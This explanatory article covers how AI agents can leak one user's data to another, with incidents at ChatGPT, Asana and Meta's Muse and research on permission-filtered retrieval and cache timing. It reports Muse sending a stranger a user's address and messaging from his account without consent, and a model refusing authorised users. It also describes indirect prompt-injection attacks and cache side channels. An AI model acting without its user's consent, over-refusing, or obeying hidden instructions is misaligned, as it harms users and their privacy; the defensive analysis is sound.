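# Cross-user data leakage in AI agents

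## What does it mean for an AI agent to leak one user's data to another?

Cross-user data leakage happens when an AI system exposes information that belongs to one person, or that others have entrusted to that person, to someone else who has no right to it. The problem is sharpest with agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a mail search or a database. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines them as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans an action, the software around it carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again.

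Privacy research on language models used to focus on memorisation, meaning whether a chatbot would repeat something from its training text. Agents read live records, and Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, argue that firms can therefore no longer enforce privacy at a single point, the final answer. A filter on that answer misses much of what an agent does. An agent draws on mail, databases, files and its own notes at once, and produces material the user never sees, such as database queries and the rows they return. It also keeps notes between sessions and often has wider access than its task requires.

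Some of the older problem remains. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, considers a firm that fine-tunes a model on its personnel files, which means training it further on them. Anyone who can use the model may then be able to extract the files' contents. The paper's rule is that a person should be allowed to use such a model only if they are allowed to read every document it was trained on. When an agent instead fetches data while it works, access can be checked for each item and each person.

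### One request from start to finish

Suppose Alice and Bob work at a firm that gives its staff an assistant that can search mail, open shared files, query the personnel database and keep notes. Bob emails Alice to ask whether they can move Thursday's meeting, and Alice tells the assistant, "Draft a reply to Bob."

The system first has to authenticate the user, which means checking that the person typing really is Alice. The Open Group, an industry standards body, defines authentication as verifying a claimed identity. Authorisation is the separate decision to grant or refuse Alice access to a particular thing. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as permitting or denying a subject access to an object. That decision usually relies on an access control list (ACL), which NIST's *access control list* entry describes as a mechanism that lists who may access a resource. The ACL on a folder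 might name Alice and the finance team but not Bob.

Often several firms, called tenants, rent the same service, and the system must then also establish which tenant Alice belongs to. Each tenant expects its data to be kept separate from the others'. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in the software that connects agents to tools, recommends that every request carry a token naming its tenant, and that the model, the search and the cache each check that token before serving any data.

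The system then has to fetch material from Alice's mailbox, because the model itself contains none of it. It most often does this by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and gives the best matches to the model before it answers. In the mail assistant that Bhatt and colleagues describe, software converts every message and attachment ahead of time into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When Alice makes her request, the software converts the request and Bob's mail in the same way, finds the stored items whose numbers are closest, and adds the top few to the model's input. The search selects items by similarity, regardless of who may read them, so somebody has to build any permission check as an extra step.

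Microsoft describes this path for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its commercial assistant in Word, PowerPoint and other office programs. A prompt first triggers a search within the customer's tenant. The prompt and the search results then go to the model, and the answer returns to the program the user has open. Microsoft says the search covers only data that the individual user has permission to access.

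The agent may also call tools. A query to the personnel database returns rows, and opening a file returns its text. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a database usually has its own access rules, while a file has none once the agent can open it, so the agent can read all of it. An agent can also have memory, meaning notes that it writes in one session and loads in another. Alice's notes might record that she likes short emails, or that she is about to hire someone.

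All of this goes into the context, the full text the model receives for one step: the request, earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results. The model then outputs either another tool call, which repeats the loop, or the draft Alice wanted.

Finally, someone receives the result. Alice sees the draft, and Bob gets it if she approves. Assistants can also send the email without her approval, which Bhatt and colleagues call the fully agentic mode. Other recipients are less visible. When an agent calls an outside service, whoever runs that service receives the contents of the call. The agent's notes go into memory, where a later session may load them, and logging systems keep copies of the intermediate steps. Lahjouji and Colaco count each of these channels as a place where data can leak, regardless of what the final answer contains.

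### Why the model keeps no record of who owns what

Before ordinary software assembles the context, it has fairly good records of the mailbox a message came from, the ACL on the folder and the account that made the request. It then joins everything into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that the model puts every token through the same computation, whatever its source. Developers can add labels to the text, and chat systems insert markers to show where the user's turn begins, but those are tokens too, and an email from Bob can imitate them. The model's input therefore contains no record of a sentence's origin that an outsider could not fake.

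*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can pass a command to a database separately from the values a customer typed into a form, and the database will then never execute those values. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where someone hides instructions in an email, page or file and an agent that reads it follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a job applicant puts invisible text in a CV, telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

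Bhattarai and Vu state the limitation as a theorem. If a system decides what counts as a command purely from the content of the text, some text will have a nonzero probability of passing for a command. Their proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that a judgement based on content can always be fooled, which is most of the conclusion. They note that the theorem does not give the rate of such failures. Training may make these attacks rare enough for some firms to accept.

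Ownership is harder still, because even honest text does not show it. The sentence "Bob earns £61,000" reads the same in an email Bob sent to Alice as in a row of the personnel database, but Alice is allowed to read only the email. Bhattarai and Vu argue more generally that authorisation is a property of the deployment, meaning the firm's decisions about who may do what, and not of the text.

Training does little to fill the gap. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the format of chat data, which normally has one slot each for the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant. When several people talk to the same agent, software typically puts each person's name before their words and places all of them in the user slot. The paper argues that this leaves models without any explicit representation of who a user is or of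 information that only some users may see. Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent handling several people's requests in one context has no reliable internal model of what belongs to whom.

A model can still follow an access rule written into its context, and Yang and colleagues measured how well models do this. They had 26 models control access to protected information, such as a salary database that an HR director may consult and an engineer may not. Simulated users asked questions, some falsely claiming authorisation. Each model received one score out of 100 for withholding information from unauthorised users and another for helping authorised ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, so much of its privacy score came from failing to help authorised users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did best overall, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness.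 Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth.

The people and records in that test were synthetic, and real offices are messier, which could raise or lower the scores. The scores are good for a judgement made from wording alone, but poor for a question that ordinary code can answer by looking up a list, giving the same answer in the tenth round as in the first.

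### Three ways for the data to cross

Three kinds of failure along the path of a request can leak data between Alice and Bob, and all three have happened in products that people use.

**Bob's data enters Alice's context.** Alice asks the assistant who could cover for her on Friday. The answer mentions Bob's hospital appointment, which Bob had told the assistant about in a separate conversation. The software had put everyone's notes into one store and searched all of it for every user. Bhattarai and Vu give a similar case from science, in which an agent learns one researcher's methods, writes them into a "playbook" for the whole group, and later reveals that person's unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group is doing. Besides shared memory, *Systematization of Knowledge* lists search indexes that mix documents with different access rules, and caches that reuse stored computation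 between requests with the same opening text.

**The agent has wider rights than the person asking.** Alice asks an assistant what engineers at Bob's grade earn. Her own login can't open the salary table, but the assistant's can, because the firm set it up with a service account, a single identity with broad rights that an application uses on behalf of all its users. The database accepts the query because it comes from a permitted account, and Bob's salary appears on Alice's screen. Every component worked as configured, but none checked Alice's own rights. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when one party gives it authority and another gets to use that authority. Reid and colleagues note that shared accounts may also leave an investigator unable to trace an action back to the person responsible.

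These two failures can overlap. A pooled memory store, for example, can be described either as a mix-up or as an agent having access to everyone's notes. Both have much the same remedy, which is to tie every fetch to the identity and permissions of the person asking. That works only if the firm has set those permissions correctly. If someone has left the salary table open to all staff, Alice technically has permission, and even a flawless check will let her see Bob's salary.

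**Alice's own data goes to Bob.** In the example of the reply about Thursday's meeting, the agent's search also finds a confidential email from HR to Alice. It describes a restructuring that the firm will announce on Thursday and that will eliminate Bob's job. The email is relevant to the request, and Alice is allowed to read it. The agent then drafts: "Thursday is difficult because of the restructuring announcement." It has put a true and relevant fact into a message to the wrong person, with no attacker involved. Alice may catch this when she reads the draft, but she can't if the agent sends email without her review.

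Bob could also cause this on purpose. His mail might contain a line, invisible to Alice, that instructs the assistant to find out what HR has written about him and include it in the reply. The assistant would still fetch the same mail from the same mailbox under Alice's own rights. Bhatt and colleagues stress that the request itself may not reveal the attack, because Alice's manager could send her an honest mail asking for the same fact. The two requests differ in who is asking and whether that person may have the answer.

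The assistant leaks the hospital appointment and the salary by fetching data it shouldn't, and it leaks the restructuring mail by sending data to the wrong person, so a control that fixes one fault may not fix the other. Suppose the firm gives the assistant exactly Alice's permissions and checks every document against them. Bob's salary and hospital appointment then stay out of her context, but the restructuring mail correctly passes the check because it is hers, and the assistant can still send it to Bob. If the firm instead makes the assistant ask for confirmation before it sends any mail, Alice can stop the restructuring mail from reaching Bob, but she still sees his salary because the assistant can show it to her without sending anything.

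Lahjouji and Colaco call the two approaches access control and information-flow control. Access control decides at the source which data the agent may reach. Information-flow control labels each piece of data, tracks it through the agent's steps, and blocks any transfer to a destination that the label forbids. In principle, labels could handle all three cases, since Alice's screen is also a destination, and a salary labeled "HR only" should not reach it. But the labels have to be right, and a system that has lost track of whose notes are whose would struggle to assign them correctly.

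Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system check who will receive information before retrieving it. When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, the search should return only what both of them may read, unless Alice expressly agrees to more. The restructuring email then never enters the context, so neither a careless draft nor a hidden instruction can leak it. This requires the system to know who will read the result before it searches.

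## Have assistants in real use exposed one person's data to another?

Yes, in March 2023 people using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories, though no attacker was involved. The fault was in ordinary software that fetched user records, not in the language model, according to OpenAI's own account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

ChatGPT's servers cached user records in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying the main database on every request. A software library kept a pool of open connections to Redis and lent each one to a single request at a time, taking it back once the reply arrived. Replies came back along each connection in a queue, and a request took whichever reply was first. If Alice's request for her record was canceled after it was sent to Redis but before the reply arrived, the connection returned to the pool with her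 record still on its way. If Bob's request then borrowed that connection, it received Alice's record.

Usually the leftover record was the wrong type, and Bob's request ended in an error. Sometimes it was the type his page expected, and the page displayed it as his own. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave the rare bug many more chances to expose data.

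Besides the titles, some users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI then found that the same bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. The details were name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a particular account page during those hours or by receiving a confirmation email sent to the wrong person. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data someone else saw was "extremely low", but it didn't publish the number.

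OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent a patch to the library's maintainers and wrote to the people affected. It also added a check that any record returned by Redis belongs to the user who requested it. The check compares two identities in ordinary code, and it would have stopped the leak even with the bug still in the library.

### Asana's connector

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project-planning software for teams, released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The server let people ask about their Asana projects from ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. UpGuard (2025), a security firm, reports that a bug, apparently present from the first release, could have let the server's users see data from other organisations. Asana found the bug on 4 June.

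Asana said the exposure was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other items within the user's own permissions. It is unclear how much that limit reduced the exposure, since a user's permissions at one firm shouldn't give access to another firm's account at all. Asana said that no hacker was involved, and there was no sign that anyone had viewed data that wasn't theirs. It told customers to review whatever they had fetched with the connector and delete anything belonging to someone else, and it offered them logs to check.

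About 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* (2025). That figure probably counts everyone who had used the connector, because those are the customers Asana notified. It is unknown how many of them, if any, received someone else's data.

Customers heard on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery. In the meantime, the public status notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the shutdown as maintenance. SANS's security newsletter *NewsBites* (2025) adds that the connector was opt-in and that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Jessica Lyons of The Register noted that the company's incident report gave no details of the coding error. The Asana case therefore shows that separation between tenants failed in a product built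 for AI tools, but engineers elsewhere can't learn from it which mistake to avoid.

### Meta's Muse

Meta released Muse, an agent that shops, fills in forms and manages its users' mail and calendars, on 8 September 2026. Later that month Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. After the buyer came to the house late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb knew nothing of the visit. Robb posted about it on social media, and Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong.

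Robb's agent was entitled to know his address, so this is the route by which Alice's own data goes to Bob. Sending an address is normal, because a buyer who collects in person needs one at some point. But Robb had not agreed to this buyer at this hour, and asking him to confirm before sending the message would have obtained his agreement.

The exposure that came to light in October involved many more people. When a Muse user shared a conversation, Meta created a public web page for it. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* explains that Meta put the conversation's title and a random identifier in the page's hostname, the part of a web address that names the server. A random identifier normally makes a link impractical to guess. But a browser has to look up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of servers, before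 it can open the page, and some companies collect and sell records of those lookups. Anyone who searched the records for Meta's domain got the complete links. If Meta had put the title and identifier after the hostname, they would not have been included in the DNS lookups.

The security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 such links with a single query and opened a few hundred. It found a small business owner's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review meant for its chief executive, and a bank fraud alert with part of an account number. It also found notes for a confidential interview with an AI laboratory, including the contact's name and the meeting time. One page held a company's holiday calendar with the names of dozens of employees, most of whom had presumably never used Muse or agreed to share anything with it.

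Infobae's *Investigadores hallaron más de 6.800 chats privados de la IA Muse* (2026) reports that Claroc alerted Meta through its bug bounty programme on 8 October and, according to Claroc's co-founder, got no reply. By 20 October, the findings were public and Meta had paused the sharing feature. According to Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, Claroc then retried a sample of the links and could no longer open them. Claroc had no evidence that anyone had misused the pages, but it had monitored only one of several channels through which people might find them.

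Many headlines called this a leak of private chats, which is a little unfair to Muse because users had asked it to share those conversations. But they had reason to expect that only people they sent the link to would read the page, and the address Meta chose let others read it too. ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had similar trouble in 2025, when shared conversations appeared in Google's search results, including more than 370,000 from Grok.

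### Telling a leak from an invention

Some Muse users reportedly received what looked like other people's messages. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts by Meta staff, and The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries its findings. Employees described a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. One man used Muse for fishing weather and tides. One day its usual message also included two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the figures were somebody else's.

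Meta's spokesman called the reports "isolated incidents" that the company had already dealt with, and said many were hallucinations, meaning the model had made the details up. Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. In late September, a member of the team behind Muse had attributed a similar report to a temporary glitch of that sort, resolved the same day. The bank message came later, so either the repair was incomplete or the cause was something else.

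According to a September 2026 report, a user of the startup Instinct's agent saw what looked like a stranger's financial document. Here too, nobody has proved that the document belonged to a real person.

A screenshot can't settle whether an assistant exposed another person's data. At best it proves that certain words appeared on a screen, and a language model can generate a bank's name and a balance to the cent for an account that doesn't exist. People who invent details tend to be vague, but a model produces exact figures as easily as vague ones, so precision isn't evidence that the data is real.

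Asking the assistant is no better. Suppose the user types, "Did you just show me someone else's file?" and the assistant apologises and says yes. The model generated that answer from its context, which contains the user's accusation but no reliable record of where each piece of text came from. It cannot inspect the connection pool or the cache, and if the original reply came from the cache, the model may not even have run when the user received it. A model trained to be polite would be expected to say yes whether or not a leak took place, and a denial would be equally weak evidence.

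Account theft can look like a leak between users. In January 2024, a ChatGPT user found strangers' conversations in his chat history, including login details from a pharmacy's support system. Android Authority's *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (2024) reports that OpenAI investigated and said that someone had stolen the user's password and that the conversations came from the thief's use of the account. The user did not believe this, but he couldn't check because ChatGPT did not let users review recent logins at the time.

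The other possibility is that the data is the user's own and reached the agent by a route the user had forgotten or never noticed. A Meta employee was alarmed when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not connected. Muse had read the message from her Android phone's notifications, which it had permission to see by default. Reuters reproduced this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, but an iPhone blocked it. So some caution is also warranted when a user says the agent could not have known something.

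Outside checks sometimes help show whether an assistant invented the data. If a document names a small company and quotes an unpublished account number, and the company confirms both, the assistant is very unlikely to have invented them. A balance with no name attached can't be checked.

The provider is in a far better position to find out, if it has kept three records. The first is the full context that the model received before it wrote the reply. If the stranger's balance is in there, the model copied it, and the second record, a log of every fetch with the owner of each item, will identify whose balance it was. If the balance isn't in the context, the model may have made it up, or the software may have delivered a genuine reply to the wrong person. To tell which happened, the provider also needs a record that ties each delivered message to the account whose request produced it. Several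 of the odd Muse messages read like replies to questions the recipients had never asked. Misdelivery would look like that, and so might an invented conversation. OpenAI used its logs in 2023 to work out whom to notify. Meta could do much the same for the bank message if it kept all three records.

### The machinery that users share

Programmers often call a tool stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that this is true only of the function the model calls. That function may rely on caches, connection pools and reused machines that serve every customer. The post calls leaks through these layers the most common privacy bug its author meets in agent systems, based on their own experience, not a survey.

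Take an answer cache. Running a large model costs money, and many people ask the same things, so a firm may store finished answers and reuse them. A semantic cache goes further and reuses an answer when a new question is merely close in meaning to an old one. Here is how it could serve Alice's answer to Bob:

1. Alice asks, "Summarise my latest invoice." The software converts her question into numbers, as a document search does, and finds nothing similar in the cache.
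2. The agent therefore does the work. It opens Alice's invoices, with her permissions, and answers: "Your latest invoice is for £4,300, from a firm of employment lawyers, due on 12 June."
3. The software stores the answer next to the numbers for the question.
4. An hour later Bob asks, "Can you sum up my most recent invoice?" His question scores, say, 0.97 for similarity to hers, and the engineers have set the threshold for reuse at 0.95.
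5. The software sends Bob the stored answer. He now knows that Alice is paying employment lawyers.

The system didn't check Bob's permissions in the last step because it didn't open a file. Alice's permissions in step 2 don't apply to Bob. The problem arises because the word "my" makes the right answer depend on who is asking, while the cache compares only the wording.

The remedy is to include the person's identity in the cache key, the label the software uses to store and look up each entry. The blog post recommends adding the tenant, which protects one company from another, but Alice and Bob work for the same company, so the key must also include the user. Engineers have a reason to resist this, because a cache that reuses answers only for the person who first asked will find far fewer matches and save much less money. A sensible compromise is to share answers that used only material open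 to everybody, such as the office opening hours, and keep the rest separate. The software then has to track what went into every answer. Even a separate cache for each user needs an expiry rule, or it will keep giving Alice facts from a folder she is no longer allowed to open.

Caches of tool results fail in the same way. Suppose an agent's tool lists unpaid invoices, and the software saves the rows under only the query's parameters, "status: unpaid". When someone at another company runs the same query, the cache returns the first company's rows. The invoice system would have withheld those rows, but the request never reached it.

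Data can also leak through reused sandboxes. Agents usually run the code they write in a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment. Starting a fresh one takes time, so some providers keep a few running and reuse them for different customers. One customer's temporary files, stored passwords and open network connections can still be there when the next customer uses the sandbox. Meta tells users that each Muse agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. If so, that would prevent this kind of leak in Muse, but it would not protect any caches or message queues outside those machines.

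Engineers can test for all of these faults. The blog post suggests planting a canary, a long random string that no other tenant could know, in one test customer's documents, notes and tool calls. The testers then run a second customer's agent through its normal work and search its answers, caches and logs for the string. A model has practically no chance of inventing the same string, so a match points to a real leak. The testers need to run both customers at once, since faults like ChatGPT's arise only when requests overlap and some of them fail. The test will still miss cases where another customer's document shaped an answer without being quoted in it. To catch those, the software has to record the identity of every document it retrieves and raise an error when one belongs to someone other than the person asking.

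### What response times give away

Model providers also run a prompt cache, which lets them reuse calculations when two requests begin with the same text. The model still writes a new answer for each request, so no one receives another person's words. But the second answer arrives sooner, and a stranger who can measure the delay may learn that somebody recently sent a prompt with that opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. In each trial, a "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured how long the first word of the reply took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 from entirely new prompts. If a provider keeps no shared cache, both sets of times should follow the same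 distribution. The researchers counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in a hundred million times.

Researchers found prompt caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model used a cache that all customers shared. At OpenAI, this was a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within one customer organisation. At most of the seven, single timings were noisy. Times measured by the customer scored between 0.71 and 0.90 for separating cached from uncached prompts, where 1.0 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5.

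An attacker has to supply a long stretch of opening text exactly, which puts most free-form messages out of reach. An application that sends the same long instructions every time, with one private detail such as a patient's name near the end, would be more exposed. An attacker who knew the instructions could try names one at a time. But each guess is itself cached, so repeating a guess would bring a quick response whether or not the name was right. Gu and colleagues say only that an attacker could do this in principle, and their audit used prompts they had written themselves.

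Gu and colleagues told each provider about the findings in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran similar tests on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between 12 November and 8 December 2025. None of the three shared a cache between separate accounts that connected to it directly, though Fireworks had done so in 2024.

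The sharing reappeared when Fahey sent requests through OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many model providers. By default, OpenRouter logs in to each provider with its own credentials, so a provider that keeps organisations apart still treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation, as happens with a shared service account. At Groq, where each reply includes the number of words read from the cache, every cross-account probe hit another account's entry. At Fireworks, the timing difference was unmistakable. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of probes hit, well below the 50% that Fahey's method required for a finding, although random prompts of that length should never match by accident. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

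Fahey warns that an attacker could rebuild a stranger's prompt piece by piece, but the experiment did not attempt this. Fahey wrote both the probe and the earlier prompt, which began with the same 3,891 tokens. The experiment established that the cache is shared but did not test how much anyone could extract from it. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access.

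### Why the cases don't give a rate

These incidents show that assistants do expose people's data without an attacker, and the ChatGPT case explains one mechanism in full. But they can't show how often this happens. OpenAI's 1.2% describes one group of subscribers on one morning. Asana's figure of 1,000 counts customers who might have been exposed over five weeks. The posts that Reuters read came largely from a group where Meta's employees report problems, while the app had more than 10 million downloads, and an unknown share of the posts describe made-up data.

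The count of apparent leaks includes some cases that were really details the assistant made up or accounts with stolen passwords, and it misses leaks that users can't detect. People notice a stranger's bank balance, but they can't tell when a stranger's document has slightly changed the figures in an otherwise normal answer. Bob, reading the invoice summary from the cache, might assume the assistant had made a mistake and ask again. What becomes public also depends on what a company records. OpenAI could count its exposed subscribers because it had logs to search, but a company that doesn't record whose data went into which answer will have few incidents to disclose, however many it has had.

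## How does an agent retrieve only the documents a user may read?

The agent relies on ordinary search software, which checks each piece of text against a record of permitted readers before the text enters the model's context. The check is simple, but if it happens at the wrong point in the process, it can protect everyone's documents and still leave a user without the ones they need.

### How the software ranks text

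Suppose the firm connects its assistant to the shared drive. A program first cuts every document into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a 40-page staff handbook covers too many subjects to make one useful search result. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a search engine that retrieves and cites chunks instead of whole files, and records the document, page and paragraph each chunk came from.

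An embedding model then turns each chunk, and later Alice's question, into a list of numbers, as in the mail assistant. Engineers call such a list a vector. One common score for how well two vectors match is cosine similarity, which for a question vector *q* and a chunk vector *d* is

*q* · *d* / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so the highest possible score is 1. The model often receives the five or ten chunks with the highest scores.

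Scoring every chunk, called exact search, is slow when there are many millions of them, so large systems use an approximate index. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual designs. A graph index links each vector to similar ones. The search starts at a fixed entry point and keeps moving to neighbours closer to the question, maintaining a running list of the best candidates. A partition index groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question. Either index can miss a good match, and recall is the share of the best matches that the search finds.

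The retrieval score doesn't depend on who is asking. If Alice asks what engineers at Bob's grade earn, a row of HR's salary table might score 0.84 and a handbook page about pay bands 0.71. The salary row ranks higher because it contains the actual figures, which is also why HR restricts it.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap, and they write down the condition that closes it. The software should return chunk *d* to user *u* for question *q* only if

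relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* **and** *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

Here *θ* is the lowest acceptable score and *P* is the firm's access policy, which returns either "permit" or "deny". A chunk has to pass both tests, so a high score can't override a "deny". The condition assumes that the system has the right identity for *u*, which is harder than it sounds when an agent acts on somebody's behalf.

Most systems return a fixed number of chunks instead of everything above a relevance threshold, so it matters whether they check permissions before or after ranking. If a system picks the ten most relevant chunks and then removes those Alice isn't allowed to read, she may get none, even when there are ten others she could read. Checking permissions first can still give her a full list of ten.

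### Where to put the check

| Position of the check | Cost | Completeness | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index for each tenant | A copy of every shared document in each index; many indexes to run | Full, since every candidate is readable | Opening the wrong index exposes another tenant's whole store |
| Filter before or during the search | A permission label on every chunk, which someone must keep current | Full with exact search; sometimes poor with an approximate index | A wrong label exposes that chunk; an omitted filter exposes the whole store to search |
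| Filter after the search | Little to build, but much wasted searching | Poor for people who may read only a small share | Forbidden chunks have already left the store and go to the model |

Separate indexes suit tenants that share nothing. *post-graph-rag* recommends giving each tenant its own section of the database, which also lets an operator delete a departing customer's data with one command. Within a single firm, people's permissions overlap, so separate indexes duplicate documents. Zhong and colleagues found that one index for each role, such as HR or finance, took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. One index per user could take over 50 times more storage than one per role and make searches less than twice as fast.

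Their own system, HoneyBee, copies only some of the shared documents. It ran up to six times faster than a shared index whose results were filtered afterwards, and needed 1.4 times the storage. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) split the data more finely, into blocks of documents that exactly the same roles may read, and report searches 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee's. They also note that for someone who may read most of the store, a single index with a filter is more efficient than any of these methods.

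Filtering before the search requires a list of the documents the user may read. In an example from OpenFGA, an open-source permissions system, the software asks for the identifiers of every document a user called Carl can view and passes them to the document store as a filter. The search then returns only chunks from those documents. This works well when Carl's list is fairly short. Filtering during the search avoids a long list because the index skips documents the user may not read. Google Cloud's *Filtered vector search in AlloyDB overview* illustrates this kind of filtering with a shopper who wants shoes of one colour. The database marks the rows with that colour and computes similarity only for those. For access control, the filter checks permission instead of colour.

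The most common approach, according to OpenFGA, is to filter results after the search. The software searches all documents, checks each result against Carl's permissions, drops the ones he may not see and passes the rest to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this "Insufficient alone", because the store has already returned the forbidden chunk and only the filter keeps it from the model. Even a filter that works perfectly may leak information. Espiritu and Cash showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) that in several widely used databases, hidden records affect how the system responds, and an ordinary user can reconstruct some of them from those effects.

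The check can also be built into the vectors themselves. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform the vectors differently for each access policy, so that a question asked under one policy matches only documents under the same policy. The search then depends less on permission labels.

The other place to check is the finished answer, which is too late because a model can paraphrase whatever is in its context. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting RAG systems, includes a test of a guard that deletes any short run of text copied from a protected source. The guard cut long verbatim copying to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, each adapted to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B. After only one question the figure was 3.3%, so a one-question test would have made the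 guard look effective. The dependable remedy is to keep forbidden text out of the context.

### What filtering afterwards costs

Suppose Alice may read 20,000 of the million chunks in a store, and assume for now that ownership is unrelated to relevance. Each of the ten best matches then has a 2% chance of being one she may read. If the agent retrieves the top 10 and then filters by permission, she gets 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 chunks on average, and the chance that she gets none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

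To keep ten chunks on average, the software has to fetch 10 / 0.02 = 500 candidates. Han and colleagues call the ratio of all the chunks in an index to the readable ones the inflation factor. Here it is 50, so the search has to examine about 50 candidates for each one it keeps. The number of readable chunks varies from question to question, so with 500 candidates Alice would get fewer than ten nearly half the time. To get at least ten in 95% of searches, the software would have to fetch nearly 800.

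OpenFGA's guide recommends fetching two or three times as many candidates as needed. That is sensible for someone who may read half of what a typical search finds, but 30 candidates would leave Alice with an average of 0.6 chunks. Default settings can also leave too few results. pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, applies filters after it scans an approximate index. In its README's example, 10% of rows pass the filter, so the default list of 40 candidates leaves about four.

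The weak part of this arithmetic is its assumption about ownership. People mostly ask about their own work, so if Alice is in marketing and asks about a campaign, many of the best matches will be hers and modest over-fetching is enough. When she asks about pay, the nearest several hundred chunks may all belong to HR, and the handbook page she is allowed to read ranks somewhere below them. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives the exact rule. If the software fetches *α* times as many chunks as it needs, it returns too few readable ones whenever the hidden share of the candidates exceeds 1 − 1/*α*. With triple fetching, this happens whenever more than two thirds of the candidates are off limits. Those questions fail every time, even though the average over all questions can look fine.

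Arceo and Narsing measured the effect on a store that could filter only after searching, fetching five times as many chunks as needed. Recall for the top five was 1.000 with 100 chunks in the store, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. It fell in inverse proportion to the store's size, as expected if the tenant's own documents stayed the same in number while other tenants' documents multiplied. The filter still kept out every forbidden chunk. A user of such a system would see no error message, but the assistant would keep failing to find documents the user knows are there.

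The release note for pgvector 0.8.0 (2024) calls this "overfiltering" and offers a setting that makes the database keep scanning until it has enough permitted rows. By default, the scan stops after about 20,000 rows. Alice could expect to find 400 readable chunks among those, which is plenty, but a contractor who may read only 100 of the million chunks could expect to find two.

For both of them, a better method is to filter first and then score every permitted chunk exactly. Comparing Alice's question with 20,000 vectors takes a small fraction of a second and finds all the best matches. The hard case is someone who may read 5% of a billion chunks. Those 50 million chunks are too many to score one at a time, so the system needs an approximate index that works with a filter.

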